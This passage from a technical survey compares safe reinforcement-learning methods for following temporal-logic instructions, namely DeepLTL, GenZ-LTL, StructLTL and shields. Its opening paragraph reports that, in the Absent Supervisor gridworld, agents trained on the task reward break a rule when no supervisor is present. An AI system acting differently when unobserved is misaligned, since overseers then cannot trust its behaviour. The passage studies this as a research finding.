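The audit includes two more tasks of this kind, both from the AI Safety Gridworlds. In Absent Supervisor, the agent must avoid a punishable action even when nobody is there to punish it. Agents trained on the task reward or on acceptance satisfied the formula half the time in all 50 seeds, while all 50 shaped agents always satisfied it. More experience may not help the agents trained on the task reward. If breaking the rule earns more reward whenever the supervisor is away, more training will only make them break it more consistently. The acceptance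 reward gives no such incentive, so the agents trained on it fell short of the best policy for their own reward.

In Whisky-and-Gold, the agent has to reach gold, and drinking whisky on the way makes all its later actions unreliable. The best policy for the task reward avoids the whisky, so here the task reward and the formula agree. Yet only 27 of 50 agents trained on the task reward learned to satisfy the formula every time, compared with all 50 in each of the other groups. When Bacchiani gave the task-reward agents more training, they matched the other groups.

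The initial training budgets weren't equal either. Agents could train for up to 10,000 episodes on the task reward, 50,000 on acceptance and 3,000 on acceptance with shaping. The shaped agents therefore did better with less experience, which is a gain in sample efficiency. The agents trained on acceptance alone may have succeeded partly because they could train for five times as many episodes as the task-reward agents.

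## Adapting to new instructions and constraints without retraining

Each agent in these comparisons learned a single task. If the designer later wants something different, how much of the old training still helps depends on what has changed. Suppose a robot drives between coloured zones on a floor:

| What changes | Example | A policy that takes formulas as input | A shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula, over known propositions | "Yellow, then green" becomes "green, then yellow" | Can attempt the new task at once | Stays valid unless the safety rule changes |
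| The propositions | Someone adds blue zones | Usually needs retraining | Needs a new computation if the safety rule mentions blue |
| The reward, under the same safety rule | Saving energy matters more than speed | Has no input for a reward | Stays valid while the agent learns the new task |
| The dynamics | The floor becomes slippery | May fail without warning | Stays valid only if its model already allows for slipping |

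An agent works "zero-shot" if it carries out a task it never trained on, without further learning. DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL and StructLTL attempt this for new formulas.

### Keeping a shield when the reward changes

Suppose the owner of the water tank switches to a tariff with cheap electricity at night. The best policy changes, because filling and heating the tank now costs less at night. But the rule against opening the valve above 93 litres still holds, because it depends only on the flow rates and the minimum switching time. The agent has to learn new action values, but the old shield protects it from the first step onward.

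Shields that allow some risk can also be kept when the reward changes, though they may fit the new task less well. Heck and colleagues' shield built from records keeps every agent within the risk limit, whatever its goal. However, it allocates the permitted risk to choices that the old agent made often, so it may block the risks that would help most in the new task. Shields with learned models have a more serious problem, because a new reward can draw the agent into places the old agent rarely visited, where the risk estimates are based on little data.

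A new task can also change the dynamics. If a delivery robot starts carrying heavy loads and needs longer to brake, its old shield may be unsafe even though the safety formula has not changed.

### DeepLTL: from a formula to a sequence

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DEEPLTL*, train one policy to follow sequences of instructions of the form "reach this while avoiding that". When the agent receives a new formula, it proceeds as follows:

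1. It translates the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton.
2. It searches for all paths from the current automaton state to a cycle that contains an accepting state.
3. It turns each path into a sequence. At each stage, the "reach" set contains the labels that move the automaton to the next state on the path, and the "avoid" set contains those that move it anywhere else. Labels that leave the automaton where it is appear in neither set.
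4. A value function, which is a neural network trained alongside the policy, estimates how well the agent would do on each sequence from its current position. The agent picks the sequence with the highest estimate.
5. The policy follows this sequence until the automaton changes state. The agent then chooses again.

Take the formula "not red until yellow, then eventually green", or (not red) U (yellow and F green). If the zones don't overlap, its automaton has two working states before the accepting one:

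| Automaton state | Reach | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for yellow | yellow | red |
| Waiting for green | green | nothing |

Suppose the robot crosses green, yellow, red and green zones, in that order. The first green zone changes nothing, because green only counts from yellow onward. Yellow moves the automaton to the second row, where red is allowed, and the second green zone completes the task. A designer who wants the robot to avoid red until the task is complete has to write (not red) U (yellow and ((not red) U green)), which puts red in the "avoid" column of both rows.

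This formula has only one path to acceptance, but "reach purple and green, in any order" has two, and DeepLTL uses the value function to choose between them. Tasks that never end, such as visiting blue and green infinitely often, produce an endless sequence, which DeepLTL cuts off after a fixed number of cycles.

The agent trains on random sequences, not formulas. It is given one at the start of each episode and receives a reward of 1 for completing it or -1 for entering anything in the current "avoid" set, which also ends the episode. The sequences begin with single targets and become harder as the agent improves.

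Because the reward is discounted, the agent may choose a faster route over a more reliable one. Jackermeier and Abate accept this trade-off because they consider efficiency important in practice. They also describe a version with eventual discounting, which would prioritize the probability of success, but leave testing it to future work.

### GenZ-LTL: one subgoal at a time

In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) argue that a policy doesn't need the whole sequence. A policy trained on short sequences may perform poorly on longer ones, and the agent may not be able to see all its later targets. Their method, GenZ-LTL, gives the policy only the current row of the table. For the worked formula, the policy first gets "reach yellow, avoid red" and later "reach green".

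GenZ-LTL also differs in treating the "avoid" set as a constraint separate from the reward. If the reward were 1 for success and −1 for a violation, then, ignoring discounting, a route with an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of a violation would be worth 0.6. A route that never causes a violation but succeeds half the time would be worth 0.5, so the agent would take the dangerous one. GenZ-LTL learns a second value, the worst safety signal the agent will encounter from its current state. The signal is 1 in a forbidden zone and −1 elsewhere, so a run is safe if its maximum stays below zero. Training looks for the highest reward among policies that meet this condition wherever possible. In practice, it enforces the condition through a penalty whose weight depends on the state, so training aims to satisfy the constraint but doesn't guarantee it.

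GenZ-LTL can also simplify the robot's observations. The robot normally has a separate set of distance readings for each colour. The method reduces these to one set for the zone to reach and one for the zones to avoid. If red is 5 metres away in some direction and purple is 3 metres away in the same direction, and both are forbidden, the "avoid" reading for that direction is 3 metres. The policy then doesn't need colour information as input.

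Some subgoals are impossible. One test formula allowed the robot to reach either magenta or a place where blue and green overlap, but no such place existed. GenZ-LTL sets a time limit for each subgoal and tries another when time runs out. In this test, the other methods tended to get stuck.

### When an early choice blocks a later goal

Pursuing one subgoal at a time works if the agent can still reach the later ones. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) built an environment where the agent sometimes can't, because all the green zones disappear for the rest of the episode when the robot first enters a purple zone.

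If "and eventually purple" is added to the worked formula, the robot has to visit yellow, then green, then purple. But the automaton accepts purple at any time because it contains no information about disappearing zones. A policy that considers one subgoal at a time may therefore go to purple whenever it looks like the easier target, and switching subgoals later won't bring green back. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their greedy approach can miss an existing solution.

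The table shows success rates with 95% intervals for four formulas that require this kind of foresight:

| Task | Points where purple is a wrong option | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple and green, in any order | 1 | 51% (49–53) | 90% (85–95) | 95% (93–97) |
| Purple or red, then green | 1 | 49% (46–52) | 77% (54–100) | 95% (93–97) |
| No red until yellow, then green; also purple | 2 | 25% (22–28) | 58% (36–80) | 84% (79–89) |
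| Red, yellow, then green without touching red again; also purple | 3 | 13% (11–15) | 47% (24–70) | 81% (73–89) |

GenZ-LTL's results almost exactly match those of an agent with an even chance of choosing purple at each point, which would succeed 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the time with one, two and three such points. DeepLTL does better because its policy and value function both receive the whole sequence, so the agent can learn not to visit purple while it still needs green. DeepLTL's wide intervals suggest that agents from some training runs learned this much better than others.

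StructLTL, the new method in this comparison, also considers the whole sequence but represents each stage differently. DeepLTL lists every label that completes a stage. With four propositions that can occur in any combination, "a and not c" covers four labels: {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. With ten propositions, "a" alone covers 512. StructLTL instead computes the shortest Boolean formula that covers the same labels and builds its representation from the formula's parts, starting with the propositions, then the "and" groups, then the "or" that joins them. The agent can therefore use what it has learned about "carrying a crate" and "in region A" for "carrying a crate in region A".

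The policy then combines the current stage with information about later ones through an attention mechanism, a network component that learns how much weight to give each part of its input. Nearer stages get more weight by default. When Jackermeier and colleagues removed the later stages from the input, the agent learned quickly at first, but its performance levelled off below that of the agent with the full input.

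### How the methods compare

In Jackermeier and Abate's experiments, every method trained for 15 million steps per environment. DeepLTL then completed 90% to 98% of episodes on six complex tasks in the zone environment, averaged over five random seeds. GCRL-LTL, an earlier method that combines policies for single propositions, completed 85% to 89%. DeepLTL also needed fewer steps, such as 303 compared with 452 on one task.

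Guo and colleagues used the same training budget and number of seeds. They tested GenZ-LTL in the zones and in a 7 × 7 grid of letters, on tasks from the DeepLTL paper and on longer ones of their own. The table gives averages over four tasks, with standard deviations for the success rates:

| Tasks | DeepLTL: success | DeepLTL: violations | GenZ-LTL: success | GenZ-LTL: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
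| Letters, earlier tasks | 87% ± 4 | 0% | 98% ± 2 | 0% |
| Letters, longer tasks | 76% ± 5 | 1% | 95% ± 3 | 0% |
| Zones, earlier tasks | 91% ± 5 | 4% | 99% ± 1 | 1% |
| Zones, longer tasks | 87% ± 8 | 3% | 98% ± 2 | 1% |

The two rates don't add up to 100% because some runs ran out of time. When it succeeded, DeepLTL took fewer steps on the earlier zone tasks (220 against 255) but more on the longer ones (505 against 409).

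Part of GenZ-LTL's lead in the letter grid comes from Guo and colleagues removing the randomness from each policy's choice of action, whereas the original DeepLTL evaluation in this grid kept it. On the same four tasks, DeepLTL succeeded 97% to 100% of the time in its own paper and 81% to 91% in Guo and colleagues' tests. GenZ-LTL's 96% to 100% is no better than DeepLTL's original results. Guo and colleagues point out that randomness also raised DeepLTL's violation rate, which they consider unacceptable where safety matters.

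The 2026 comparison used ten seeds and 512 test episodes per seed. Agents trained for 20 million steps in the zones where purple removes green, and for 200 million in a simulated warehouse where a robot picks up crates and vases. Here are five of the 18 finite tasks, with 95% intervals:

| Task | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zones: no red until green, then yellow; also red | 87% (84–90) | 92% (91–93) | 93% (92–94) |
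| Zones: all four colours | 78% (73–83) | 51% (49–53) | 92% (90–94) |
| Warehouse: hold a vase in region B, avoiding region A and the door until then | 95% (94–96) | 84% (65–94) | 95% (94–96) |
| Warehouse: put down a crate and a vase together in region B | 58% (34–81) | 78% (49–98) | 97% (94–99) |
| Warehouse: put down a crate in region A and a vase at the door | 52% (33–71) | 74% (52–92) | 88% (70–98) |

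StructLTL didn't have the highest success rate on every task. In one warehouse task, the robot had to reach region A without picking anything up, then visit the door and region B. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 93% of episodes, DeepLTL in 88% and StructLTL in 80%. Jackermeier and colleagues describe StructLTL's violation rates as generally lower than the others', but show them only as training curves.

### Why the ranking changes

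GenZ-LTL performed much better than DeepLTL in 2025 but much worse on some tasks in 2026. Irreversible events explain much of this reversal. In the ordinary zone environment, visiting the colours in a poor order usually only wastes time, so looking ahead matters less than avoiding forbidden zones. But when visiting a purple zone removes the green ones, a poor order makes the task impossible.

GenZ-LTL can simplify its observations only if the sensors give the same kind of reading for every proposition. Colours meet this condition, but "carrying a crate" and "in region A" don't, so GenZ-LTL could not use the simplification in the warehouse. In the zone environment, removing the simplification lowered success on the first task in the table from 92% to 81%. With it, GenZ-LTL completed most zone tasks in fewer steps than StructLTL.

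DeepLTL struggled most when several propositions had to be true at once. Jackermeier and colleagues tested this directly by training agents in the warehouse on combinations of at most two propositions and evaluating them on combinations of three. When the robot had to hold a crate and a vase in region A and then put both down there, StructLTL succeeded in 96% of episodes, GenZ-LTL in 59% and DeepLTL in 4%.

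The robot's body can matter even more. Guo and colleagues replaced the simple robot in the zones, which only has to steer and accelerate, with a simulated four-legged one that fails if it falls on its head. With this robot, GenZ-LTL succeeded 95% of the time on the four earlier tasks and DeepLTL 9%. The researchers kept the networks and training settings unchanged, so better settings might narrow the gap.

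Both later papers also chose test conditions that suited their own methods. Guo and colleagues wrote longer tasks with more prohibitions, while Jackermeier and colleagues added the disappearing zones and the warehouse. These tests are reasonable, but a developer should check which of them resembles the intended application before relying on an overall ranking.

### New propositions and changed dynamics

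GenZ-LTL can handle a new colour because its policy only receives readings for "reach" and "avoid". Guo and colleagues increased the number of colours from four to ten without retraining, and success stayed between 91% and 96%, with violations at 2% to 3%. DeepLTL learns a separate representation for each label, so even replacing blue with red makes it fail. In GenZ-LTL, a new colour still needs a sensor that works like the others. GenZ-LTL has no suitable reading for other kinds of proposition, such as one about the robot's speed, and Guo and colleagues call this an open challenge. *PlatoLTL* instead uses propositions that have parameters.

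Changes to the layout are easier to handle than changes to the dynamics, because training already places the zones at random. When Guo and colleagues made the zones larger or more numerous, every method got worse, but GenZ-LTL kept the highest success rate and the lowest violation rate. The experiment with the four-legged robot doesn't test adaptation to new dynamics, because both methods trained on that robot from scratch.

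A policy trained on a dry floor may not behave sensibly on a slippery one. Its value function would also be wrong, so it might choose a narrow passage between forbidden zones because that route was safe on the dry floor. A shield built for the old dynamics can fail too, as the ordinary shield did in Georgescu and colleagues' 2025 Seaquest tests.

### What zero-shot learning costs

A zero-shot agent needs no new experience and little computation to follow a new formula. In the warehouse, building the automaton took about 0.4 seconds and the policy network took 0.2 milliseconds per decision, though very complex formulas can produce enormous automata. Such agents are "sample-efficient" only in adapting to new formulas, because they first train for 15 to 200 million steps.

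General training saves steps overall only if the agent is given enough tasks. If an ordinary agent needed a million steps to learn each formula, 15 million steps of general training would equal the total for 15 formulas, and 200 million the total for 200. The three papers mainly compare general agents with one another, so they don't establish how many tasks are actually needed. The number hardly matters in a fast simulator, since ten warehouse agents trained in parallel in about three hours on one graphics card. But a physical robot that takes ten steps a second would need 17 days of continuous operation for 15 million steps and 231 days for 200 million.

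Nor is this training a form of safe exploration. The agents learn to avoid forbidden zones by entering them and receiving a penalty.

A high success rate after training doesn't guarantee safety. If an agent had no violations in 500 independent test runs, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for its true violation rate would still extend to about 0.7%. The risk grows with task length. Guo and colleagues tested agents that had to keep visiting blue and green while avoiding yellow and magenta, in episodes ten times as long as those in training. GenZ-LTL broke the rule in 7% of runs and DeepLTL in 39%. If episodes were another ten times as long and GenZ-LTL's risk per step stayed constant, about half of its runs would contain a violation. All three methods also assume correct labels.

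A shield could enforce permanent rules while the policy follows changing instructions, since a post-shield works with any policy. However, the policy's value function would have been learned without the shield, so the agent might keep choosing a route that the shield blocks. GenZ-LTL's time limit would at least make the agent try another subgoal if the formula allows one.
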